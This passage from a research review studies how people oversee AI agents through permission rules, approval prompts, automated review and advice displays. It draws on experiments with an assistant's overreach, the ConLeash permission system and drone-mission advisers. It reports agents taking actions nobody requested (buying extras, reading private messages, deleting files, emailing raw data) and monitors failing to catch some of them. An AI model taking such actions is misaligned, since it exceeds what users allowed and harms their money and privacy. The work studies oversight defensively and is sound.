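Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The people who wrote the rules therefore had to decide on most of the overreach themselves.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | People approved 133 and refused 66 |
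| Allow | 15 | All 15 ran without a prompt |
| Never | 31 | The software blocked all 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 ran, 97 did not |

Participants had manually approved 133 (90%) of the 148 overreach actions that ran. All but two of the 35 participants approved at least one.

Users may have chosen "ask" partly because the categories were too broad for a firm answer. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Yan suggests narrower rules based on details such as the recipient, amount or purpose. A spending cap would have failed here because the ride cost more than either unrequested purchase, the $25 lounge pass or the $12 travel insurance. The rule would have had to depend on the payment's purpose, which is much harder for software to check.

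Broad categories can't fully explain this, though. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything legitimate. Yet 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and two chose "allow". If those 23 had chosen "never", their rules would have stopped another 32 actions, and the group would have blocked 52.7% of the overreach instead of 39.6%. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and keeping the choice open may have seemed careful.

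Even people with firm views hesitated to turn them into rules. In 22 cases, someone who later wrote rules had marked both examples in a category "allow" or both "never" before the simulated day. They wrote the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in 10.

Yan's screen had no option selected in advance, but some products ask by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview version of Windows in which users can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" (the default) or "Never allow" for each agent's access to their files. Each choice covers six folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures, so a user can't set a rule in advance that lets an agent sort photos but keeps it out of tax papers.

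Users of coding agents tend to do the opposite. About half of Claude Code's users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Those developers had already answered many prompts and wanted fewer, whereas Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any. With longer use, people might well change some "ask" rules to "allow" rules.

A firm rule also needs software that can identify the actions the rule covers. The experiment used fixed categories that Yan had checked by hand, but Yan also built a program in which an AI model sorts real tools into categories. In a simulation, "never" rules applied through this program failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Passing the model's less confident answers to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model had assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. The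 model classifies a tool using only its name, description and input format, so it would put an email of summary totals in the same category as an email of raw invoice rows.

### Why people approved more after writing rules

When an overreaching action did trigger an approval prompt, people who had written rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked to approve every action. The gap appeared for all seven actions.

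| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automatic review | Under "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
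| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Hardly anyone minded the call to the airport, so approving it may not have been a mistake. With that call excluded, the three rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern doesn't depend on it.

The comparison is unfair as it stands, because only actions under "ask" rules reached the user. Someone who would have refused to let the assistant read private messages may have written a "never" rule instead, so their refusal isn't counted. This raises the approval rate for the remaining prompts.

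It can't explain the whole gap, however. If the software had also asked the rule-writers about the 46 actions that their "allow" and "never" rules settled, and they had refused all 46 but answered the other prompts as they actually did, they would still have approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54.3%. That is 14 percentage points more than the people who were asked about every action.

Recruitment could also have skewed the result. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. These later recruits might have been less careful, so Yan repeated the analysis with the initial randomised sample of 94 people, only 16 of whom had written rules. Those 16 still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the people asked to approve everything (interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than those with automatic review (4.4 to 33.5).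 The extra recruits therefore didn't create the result.

The original group sizes of 34, 44 and 16 are still odd, because chance would rarely produce that split if people were equally likely to be assigned to each group. The study counts only people who finished, so more people may have given up when they had to write rules first. If the more cautious people left, those who stayed would approve more for reasons unrelated to the rules.

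The evidence shows fairly well that this set of rules and prompts, as a whole, protected people less than approving each action did. It doesn't show that writing rules makes people less careful, and the possible reasons for the difference are conjecture.

People who have set rules may feel protected and relax. Research on privacy offers some support for this. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. Some students gave permission to publish an answer by answering the question, and could withhold it by leaving the question blank. Others had boxes to tick if they agreed to publication. These students released more answers, and those with a separate box for each question released the most. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that feeling in control of what they released made people worry less about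 what others might do with it.

However, Yan's rule-writers didn't report feeling more in control than the other participants. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling didn't indicate better protection. A single rating at the end of the session might miss a brief sense of safety at the moment of approval, but it is the only direct measurement, and it doesn't support the conjecture.

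Another possible reason is that the prompt looked like good behaviour. When the assistant asks about travel insurance, a person who told it to ask before spending money sees it following that rule. They could then easily consider whether they mind the insurance instead of whether they requested it, and many people don't mind paying $12 for insurance. Nobody asked participants for their reasons, so this too is a guess.

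Approval fatigue is a less likely cause, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach, and 18 prompts are far fewer than a coding agent can produce in an afternoon. A cleaner experiment would have only one of two groups write rules, then give both groups the same 18 prompts.

### Being asked as a warning

People with automatic review learned from Yan's instructions that the assistant would handle the actions it judged to fit the request and ask about those it was unsure of. Each prompt was therefore a sign that the action had already raised a doubt, a clue that people who had to approve every action lacked. Seven of the ten prompts in the automatic review group concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the other group, so people with automatic review had good reason to be more suspicious.

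They approved 46.1% of the overreach, against 40.3% in the group that approved every action. Chance could easily explain a difference of this size. Treating every decision as independent gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 14, and the true interval is wider. A small warning effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

They also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8. Their prompts included fewer of the easy cases that people can approve quickly, so the extra time may not mean they paid closer attention.

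Several features of the design could have weakened the clue. Participants read about it once, and the individual prompts didn't repeat it. Some of the doubts were also unnecessary, since the model passed requests on to participants to move a promotional email to the trash and to delete a duplicate copy of the itinerary. Participants might also have read a statement that the assistant was "unsure" as a polite question about their preferences, rather than a sign that the action fell outside the task.

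Experiments with other kinds of AI suggest that the message shown with each case affects people's decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people wildlife-camera photographs and asked whether an animal was present. An AI system had been too uncertain to classify any of these photographs. People were right 61.9% of the time when a photograph was labelled "AI model deferred", compared with 58.4% when it had no label. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated more because the label led them to expect a difficult image, though they didn't test this. People did worse when they also saw the AI's guess.

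A similar message had a harmful effect on doctors and other clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI tool estimated how likely each of three causes was. The tool withheld its estimate and displayed "the model defers to you" where the estimate was wrong, and in a few cases where it was right.

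When a patient had one of those causes, the clinicians failed to treat it 42% of the time, compared with 31% without the tool. The rate of unnecessary treatment stayed at about 40%. All the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some nevertheless read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the causes with visible scores came to mind more easily. Everyone saw the cases without AI first, so the order may have contributed. The increase in missed treatment was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, although that comparison was exploratory.

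Neither experiment involved approving an action, and their results conflict. Given these results and Yan's, it is risky to assume that people will treat a request as suspicious just because software selected it for their review. For instance, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after several blocks in a row, and a user who sees only an ordinary prompt could easily miss how unusual the situation is.

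A prompt could state the reason for the doubt, such as "You didn't ask for a lounge pass." That would probably work better than a general notice at the start, but people might then stop checking requests that lack such a message.

The result also affects how much credit automatic review deserves. The model in Yan's study detected every overreach action, but nearly half of them still ran. If the software had blocked all ten doubtful actions, no overreach would have run, but the assistant would also have failed to do three of the 11 things the user needed, including booking the ride.

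### Approving a boundary instead of a single call

Yan proposes software that detects repeated approvals and suggests a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as one allowing messages to a particular person. ConLeash, the permission program that Li and colleagues published in May 2026, offers a rule at the first request. Its prompt shows an actual call and a choice of narrower or broader limits that would cover it, so the user doesn't have to imagine future cases from a category name.

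ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (such as reading, writing or deleting). A permission sets a limit on each. A later call runs without a prompt only if it falls inside an existing permission on all four:

call ⊑ permission if source ⊑ allowed source, destination ⊑ allowed destination, sensitivity ⊑ allowed sensitivity, and effects ⊑ allowed effects

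The symbol ⊑ means "is contained in". A file is contained in its folder, and the folder in the computer's file system. Reading is contained in a permission to read and write, but writing isn't contained in a permission to read.

In Li and colleagues' example, the agent wants to search for pricing data in the folder /project/sales/. The user can limit the search to the current file or allow it throughout the folder, and chooses the folder. The table shows how this permission to read non-sensitive data would apply to later requests.

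| Later request | Inside the boundary? | What ConLeash does |
|---|---|---|
| Search another file in /project/sales/ | Yes | Runs the call without a prompt |
| Search /home/ | No, the source is outside the folder | Asks the user |
| Delete a file in /project/sales/ | No, the permission covers reading only | Asks the user |
| Read a file of passwords in /project/sales/ | No, the data is sensitive | Asks the user |

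If the user approves the search of /home/, they can again choose how far to widen the boundary. When several permissions and prohibitions cover a call, the narrowest applies, and if the narrowest ones conflict, the program prompts the user to decide. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and no later permission can override these.

This arrangement handles some cases that Yan's four categories couldn't. A user could let the assistant delete files in a folder of duplicates and still be notified if it tried to delete a work timesheet stored elsewhere. The arrangement would help less with the two unrequested purchases, which differed from the required one only in purpose.

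In the invoice case, suppose the user had already allowed the agent to email files from the invoice folder to the auditor. That permission would cover the email with report.csv, so the agent would send it without a prompt. Marking the raw rows as sensitive would bring the prompt back, but a correct file of totals would also trigger it, as in other systems that track where data came from.

### What the ConLeash study measured

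Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people in one-on-one video calls of about an hour. For the main comparison, each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt, where granting lasting permission allowed every use of a tool. The tasks replayed recorded agent actions, and in four of the six the agent overstepped at some point. In one, for example, it sent a project update to the intended company, then emailed confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

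Participants chose lasting permissions more often with ConLeash than with the ordinary prompt, and 41.9% of calls ran without interrupting anyone because earlier approvals covered them. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' median rating for understanding what they were authorising was 5 with ConLeash and 4 with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash also scored one point higher both for being quick to answer and for not being disruptive. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

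In three more tasks with a live agent, participants wrote their own prohibitions, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash turned 45 of the 48 prohibitions into working rules. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos", which an ordinary user might well write.

These results show that people liked and used narrower choices, but not that they refused more bad actions. If a participant approved the email after ConLeash asked about the contractors, the outcome would have been as bad as with the ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues also don't report how wide a boundary people usually picked, which matters because a boundary as wide as a whole folder can include files the user has forgotten.

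The sample was small and unusual, with 16 participants recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, nine of whom used AI agents at least daily. Most said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. Participants may also have rated the system more favorably because one of its developers was on the call. The ordinary prompt offered no narrow lasting permission, so the study can't separate the benefit of this particular design from the benefit of having any option between "once" and "always".

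In a technical test on 50 recorded sessions from six developers, ConLeash flagged 278 of 291 calls that crossed a boundary, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. However, the researchers defined a crossing by ConLeash's own rules, and the two tools do different jobs. Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, whether or not the user has approved something similar before. In one session, an agent that had been working on one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation, but ConLeash would have sent it to the user.

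ConLeash still relies partly on AI judgement. A language model first works out each call's four properties, which took 4.7 seconds on average, and ordinary code then compares them with the permissions in a few milliseconds. If the model gets a property wrong, the comparison can give the wrong result.

Lasting permissions also make a mistaken approval more harmful. Yan's participants approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages under "ask" rules. If they had been able to make their answers permanent, a single mistaken approval could have given the agent continuing access.

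In *AC4A*, permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't end the agent's access if another still covers it. The user has to keep track of the overlaps. For example, someone who removes an agent's permission to read a file would need to see that an older permission still lets the agent read the whole folder.

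## Recommendations to operators of uninhabited vehicles

Permission prompts and standing rules leave users to judge whether an action is acceptable, but an oversight interface can also recommend an answer. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have studied such recommendations in simulated missions with uninhabited vehicles (drones and other vehicles with no crew). Most of their experiments gave every participant a recommendation and varied how fully the screen explained it, so they couldn't show the effect of the recommendation itself. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) isolated that effect by removing the recommendation on half of the missions and leaving the rest of the display in place.

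### One mission with numbers

The participant sees a map with a search area and two vehicles, and has to choose the better vehicle for the mission. Each vehicle has scores for the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it would use. Lower scores are better. Each measure has a weight for the mission, and the right choice is the vehicle that scores lower on the measures that together carry more of the total weight.

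Conditions along the route change the scores. A thunderstorm marked "T +14", for example, adds 14 minutes to the travel time of a vehicle whose path crosses it. The map shows four such symbols per mission, but some lie on neither path and do not affect the scores.

In the invented mission below, a storm lies on vehicle 2's path.

| Measure | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
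| Travel time | 20% | 34 | 22 + 14 = 36 | Vehicle 1 |
| Discoverability | 40% | 30 | 45 | Vehicle 1 |
| Fuel | 40% | 52 | 44 | Vehicle 2 |

Vehicle 1 is better on measures that carry 60% of the weight, so it is the right choice. Suppose the automated adviser accounts for the storm but adds 10 minutes to vehicle 2's travel time instead of 14. Its estimate for vehicle 2 is then 32 minutes, less than vehicle 1's 34, so it recommends vehicle 2. The four-minute error changes the recommendation even though travel time is the least important measure.

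Some errors in the adviser's information don't make its recommendation wrong. If it had put vehicle 1's fuel score at 56 instead of 52, for example, its recommendation would still have been right. The researchers included errors like this so that people couldn't do well by rejecting the advice whenever they saw a mistake.

### Goals, reasoning and projected outcomes

The experiments draw on a model of transparency that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It has three levels:

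- Level 1 shows the system's goals and what it proposes to do.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning. According to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), this includes the constraints the agent considers.
- Level 3 adds the outcomes it projects, such as an arrival time or a chance of success.

The vehicle displays correspond only roughly to these levels. The table shows what each would reveal about the adviser's mistake with the storm.

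| Display | What the screen shows about vehicle 2's travel time | How a participant could find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | How much weight the adviser gives to travel time | Work out both vehicles' scores from the map |
| Medium transparency | The adviser's final score of 32 | Add 22 and 14, and compare the result with 32 |
| High transparency | The storm symbol, the original 22, the adjustment of +10 and the final 32 | Compare the +10 with the +14 on the map |

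The high-transparency display counts as level 3 because it shows the adviser's projection of how route conditions will affect each vehicle, though not whether the mission will succeed. Each display also keeps everything from the one before. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found this cumulative design in every study it covered. A benefit of the high-transparency display therefore can't be attributed to the projected outcomes alone.

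An AI agent's approval request could show the same three levels. For report.csv, the goal would be to give the auditor the reconciled figures, the reasoning might include that the auditor is an approved recipient, and the projected outcome would be that the auditor receives raw invoice rows. But level 2 shows the constraints the agent considers, which may differ from those the user set. If the agent had lost the constraint "summary totals only", it would leave it off the list. Hossain and colleagues' ledger avoids this problem by quoting the user.

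### Removing the recommendation

Gegoff and colleagues analysed the results of 142 students, who each completed 120 missions. On half of the missions, a yellow outline and a larger picture marked a recommended vehicle, and this recommendation was correct 82.5% of the time. The other half had no recommendation. The researchers also divided the students into three groups. Throughout the missions, one group saw no additional information, one saw the medium display and one saw the high display. After each choice, students with either display had to say whether the system's information had been accurate.

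| | With a recommendation | Without one | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen | 89% | 85% | 0.16 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 16.1 s | 17.4 s | 0.06 |
| Information correctly judged accurate or inaccurate | 93% | 94% | 0.05 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in results that a factor explains after the analysis has set aside the other factors. For a comparison of two conditions it follows from the test statistic F and the degrees of freedom ν, a number close to the sample size:

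partial η² = F / (F + ν)

For the choice of vehicle, F was 27.0 and ν was 139, which gives an effect size of 0.16. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large, so the recommendation had a large effect on accuracy, even though the adviser was right slightly less often than the students were without its help. An adviser can help people who are more accurate than it is if it makes different mistakes and they can sometimes tell which of its answers to reject.

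The students judged the information slightly less accurately when they also had a recommendation. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but amounts to about one more misjudged mission in 100. The effect size looks larger because each student did the task both with and without recommendations, which makes a small but consistent change stand out. Gegoff and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people examine a display more closely when they have to decide unaided. The score combines missed errors with false suspicions, so it doesn't show which became more common.

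The drop might be larger outside the laboratory. These students knew they would have to answer a question about the information after every choice, which gave them a reason to check it. Someone approving an agent's actions usually only has to decide whether to allow them.

Additional information had a less certain effect. With a recommendation, students who saw one of the two fuller displays chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, about five percentage points more often than students who saw neither (d = 0.50, where d is the gap in standard deviations). Without a recommendation, they chose correctly 86% of the time, at most about two points more often than the others, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information improved choices only alongside a recommendation.

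The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The difference between a gain of five points and a gain of two or less may be due to chance, as a direct comparison found no significant difference (p = 0.28). The researchers had expected the opposite, that the information would help people more when they had no recommendation. The results don't support that idea, but they don't establish that information is useless without advice.

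Extra information also took time to read, so correct decisions took 17.8 seconds with a fuller display and 14.2 seconds without one. But the high display, which showed more than the medium one, was faster to use (15.7 seconds against 19.9), and students rated it less tiring. The medium display showed only a final score, so people had to work out the sum behind it. An approval screen that shows a conclusion without the steps may likewise take longer to check than a longer screen that includes them.

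The 89% includes the 17.5% of missions where the recommendation was wrong. As with Skitka's students, the average could improve while decisions on those missions got worse, so results for good and bad advice need to be reported separately.

### What people did with good and bad advice

Those figures come from a study of 131 students, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). Each student completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency display. Every mission came with a recommendation, which was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the recommendation also included the adviser's level of confidence. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommended vehicle or choose the other.

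The table gives the averages that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report. Here d′ measures how well people told good advice from bad, and a negative c means they tended to accept advice.

| | Low transparency, no confidence shown | High transparency, no confidence shown | Low transparency, confidence shown | High transparency, confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
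| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Usability (0–100) | 57.3 | 61.0 | 57.8 | 61.1 |

Greater transparency improved nearly everything except the rejection of bad advice. In 100 missions without stated confidence, 25 of them with bad advice, an average student using the low-transparency display would wrongly reject about 11 good recommendations and accept seven bad ones. With the high-transparency display, the student would wrongly reject about seven good recommendations and still accept seven bad ones. Overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.5%, entirely because students accepted good advice more often.

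Transparency helped the students accept more good advice but not reject more bad advice. This pattern raises d′ and necessarily moves c towards acceptance, so the shift in response bias doesn't mean that they accepted more bad advice. If their ability to tell good advice from bad had improved by the same amount without a stronger leaning towards acceptance, they would have accepted about 89% of the good advice and rejected about 77% of the bad.

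One possible reason is that the high display made good advice easy to confirm but some errors hard to notice. When the adviser overlooked a storm, the display showed no storm symbol above the bar, and people find it hard to notice a missing symbol. A wrong number beside a symbol should be easier to catch. The reported averages combine both kinds of error, so they can't be used to test this explanation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest more generally that people may not examine a detailed display closely enough to verify the advice.

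Distrust didn't prevent the errors either. Students accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though their average trust stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every condition.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern after pooling six experiments from its authors' research group that compared low and high transparency. On average, high transparency increased acceptance of good advice, sensitivity and the tendency to agree, and it shortened decision times. It had no reliable effect on the rejection of bad advice. However, an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, found that transparency lowered both sensitivity and the rejection of bad advice.

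### When the adviser says how sure it is

The students who saw stated confidence learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. These labels were accurate, and each appeared on half of the recommendations. The table averages the results for the two displays, and its last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
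|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Good advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Right vehicle chosen | 82% | 88% |
| Right vehicle if the student had always agreed | 60% | 90% |

People were more inclined to agree with the adviser, and decided faster, when the label showed high confidence. But they were no better at telling good advice from bad with one label than with the other, and the students who saw confidence labels did no better overall than those who didn't.

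Signal detection theory gives the leaning that would make someone right as often as possible. If the adviser is right a share r of the time, and both kinds of mistake matter equally, then

best c = ln((1 − r) / r) / d′

For "somewhat confident" advice, this gives about −0.22, almost exactly the students' average. For "highly confident" advice, it gives about −1.22, so the students, at −0.53, were too sceptical to get as many answers right as possible. This is why they did slightly worse than if they had always agreed with the advice. Each student saw only ten pieces of bad advice marked "highly confident", so the figures for that label are rough.

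Students also never had a reason to reject advice outright because of its label, since even advice marked "somewhat confident" was more likely to be right than wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with McGuirl and Sarter's experiment on pilots dealing with ice, where confidence information did reduce automation bias. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could improve by always doing the opposite of what it recommended.

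The EDPS and many of Faas and colleagues' participants favour displaying certainty scores. The vehicle results suggest that these scores change how readily people agree, which is useful if the scores are accurate. But if an adviser gives a high score because it lacks a crucial fact, displaying the score makes people more likely to approve its mistake. In the invoice case, a checker that had information showing the auditor was an approved recipient, but none about the contents of report.csv, might give a very high score.

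### A more reliable adviser

People have less reason to check an adviser that is usually right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared advisers that were reliable on 65% and 90% of missions. A mission counted as reliable only if both the information and the recommendation were accurate, so even the less reliable adviser named the right vehicle more than 65% of the time. The 193 participants saw either the medium or the high display.

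With the medium display, people used good advice much less accurately when it came from the less reliable adviser. The high display removed this disadvantage, probably because people could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of by the adviser's record.

With the high display, people rejected 76% of bad advice when the adviser was less reliable and 65% when it was more reliable. The planned comparison of these two figures was significant (d = 0.43), but the main analysis found no reliable effect of the adviser's reliability on rejection. Participants with the 90% adviser had at most 12 missions with bad advice each, so their individual rejection rates are imprecise. The researchers also told one group that its adviser was "highly reliable" and the other that errors might be fairly common, so the instructions may have produced some of the difference.

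If the drop is real, people check least when a bad recommendation is rarest. That may be a sensible use of effort, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person accepts 85% of good advice and rejects 60% of bad advice. Their accuracy depends on r, the share of advice that is right:

accuracy = 0.85r + 0.60(1 − r)

| Adviser is right | Accuracy of the person who checks | Accuracy from always agreeing |
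|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 78.75% | 75% |
| 90% of the time | 82.5% | 90% |

With the better adviser, this person gets more answers right than before but would do better still by agreeing every time. More generally, if H is the share of good advice a person accepts and R the share of bad advice they reject, checking beats always agreeing only when

r < R / (R + 1 − H)

Here the limit on adviser accuracy is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. For the 2024 students who saw the high display without stated confidence, it was about 89%. When an adviser's accuracy is above the limit, reviewers wrongly reject more than one good recommendation for every extra mistake they catch.

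### Why accuracy can hide the mistake that matters

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Out of 1,000 recommendations from the 90% adviser, someone who always agrees makes 100 mistakes, all by accepting bad recommendations. The person who checks makes 175 mistakes, accepting only 40 bad recommendations but rejecting 135 good ones.

Let K be how many times worse it is to accept a bad recommendation than to reject a good one. The total harm is 100K if the operator always agrees and 135 + 40K if the operator checks, so checking is better whenever K is greater than 2.25. K easily exceeds 2.25 if accepting a bad recommendation loses a vehicle and rejecting a good one delays it by ten minutes.

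Checking is harder to justify when bad recommendations are rarer. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were bad and the person's habits stayed the same, they would catch six of them and wrongly reject about 149 good ones. Checking would then be worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation were at least about 25 times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

In the vehicle experiments, accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one had the same result, because the operator sent the wrong vehicle either way. Accuracy is a fair summary of performance on such a task. It would be a poor measure of a screen for approving an agent's actions, because a reviewer can usually send a wrongly refused email later but can't take back report.csv once the auditor has it.

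The kind of mistake an aid makes also affects how people respond to it. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compared a collision warning that tended to miss dangers with one that tended to raise false alarms, in a simulated drone task with 68 participants. People acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and were more willing to treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety when it was prone to false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount in both cases.

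A designer who tunes an automated check to flag more of an agent's actions may lose some of the benefit, because people will take each flag less seriously. Flagging fewer actions will make each flag more convincing, but the check will miss more dangers.

### Raising the stakes

Operators might be expected to examine advice more carefully when a mistake would be costly. Two experiments that varied the cost reached different results.

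In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used money to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the automation's advice with a calculator but paid a penalty each time. On high-risk missions they checked more often, rejected more of the bad advice and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency made them check less often and didn't make their decisions more accurate.

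Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used the same kind of incentive with 73 students in the first of two new experiments. The screen marked each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission reduced the student's bonus more. This time, the stakes had no significant effect on accuracy or how long students took.

The researchers considered that the students might not have felt the risk, but thought this unlikely because the incentive had worked before. The calculator may explain part of the difference, though this is a guess. It gave people a separate way to check, and because using it cost money, they had a reason to save it for the missions that mattered. In the later experiment, participants could only look harder at the screen. Neither experiment put anything at risk beyond part of a payment.

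Simply telling people to be careful seems to do little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), when people's trust in the adviser was inappropriate, they received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display. This feedback didn't make them more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

Many approval screens show details only when the operator clicks for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues expected this to help, because someone who asks for information presumably thinks it is worth reading. They let students choose between the low and high displays on each of 50 missions and compared the results with missions where the display was fixed. The adviser was right 80% of the time.

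Students chose the high display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, which had 88 participants, even though choosing it carried no penalty and it appeared without delay. Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it. Being able to choose didn't help them tell good advice from bad any better than either fixed display did.

This is weaker evidence against optional detail than it first appears. The fixed high display didn't significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment, so there may have been little benefit for optional detail to increase. The first experiment mixed low and high displays and let students preview each mission, which may have interfered with the usual effect. In the second, the high display helped people who used it in the last of three blocks of missions, but not those who used it in the first. People may need practice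 before a detailed display helps them, so testing a new approval screen on first-time users could underestimate its benefit.

In the first experiment, students tended to ask for more detail on missions they rated as more difficult. They rated each mission before choosing a display, and the missions where they chose the high display had an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes made hardly any difference, with students choosing the high display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones.

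A reviewer who opens the details of an approval request only when it seems difficult would leave them closed for a request to email one file to a known auditor, which is easy to understand but may be hard to undo. If the same tendency holds for agents, software should open the details by default for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

### Differences from approving an agent's action

The students always chose between two vehicles, one of which was correct, so rejecting a bad recommendation meant choosing the correct one. A reviewer who refuses an agent's request must still decide whether the agent should try again, change the file or stop. Refusing well can therefore take more work than approving, which gives reviewers a reason to approve. The students had no such reason in the vehicle task.

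The word "recommendation" also means different things in the two settings. When an agent asks to send report.csv, it has already picked an action, much as the adviser picks a vehicle. If a separate checker then advised the reviewer to approve or refuse, that would be a second recommendation, about whether to accept the first. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of adding or removing only this advice on an AI agent's approval request. The vehicle results make it plausible that the advice would raise average accuracy and slightly reduce scrutiny, but those experiments did not measure either effect on such requests.

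In the two experiments on removing advice and stating confidence, 17.5% to 25% of recommendations were wrong. Students expected errors and had regular practice in finding them. They also had everything they needed on one screen, because the map always showed the true conditions. A reviewer who sees only a command can't check it this way, and transparency about the agent's reasoning doesn't replace the missing information. In the worked mission, for example, a reviewer who can't see the +14 has no reason to question the +10.

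After every mission, the screen showed students whether they and the adviser had been right. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The feedback gave students a chance to learn which errors the adviser tended to make and to correct their own habits. By contrast, a reviewer who lets a bad action through may find out weeks later or never, and may take a day without complaints as proof of good judgement.

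Finally, the participants were mostly students with less than an hour of training, and they worked on one task at a time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies of experts, including nuclear plant operators and ship navigators, have also generally found that transparency improves performance. But those experts were often supervising a system and stepping in when necessary, which is more like watching an agent work than answering its requests one by one.

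## Judges with risk scores, and methods that make reviewers decide first

Unlike the students in the vehicle experiments, judges who use risk scores are experienced professionals whose decisions can send someone to jail. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on these scores, most of it from the United States. It concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and finds no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. The review isn't exhaustive, and its best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

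### A randomised trial in bail hearings

After an arrest in Dane County, a court officer called a commissioner decides whether the person can go free before trial without paying (a signature bond) or must first deposit money with the court (cash bail). A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, based on their age, charge and criminal record. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner can ignore.

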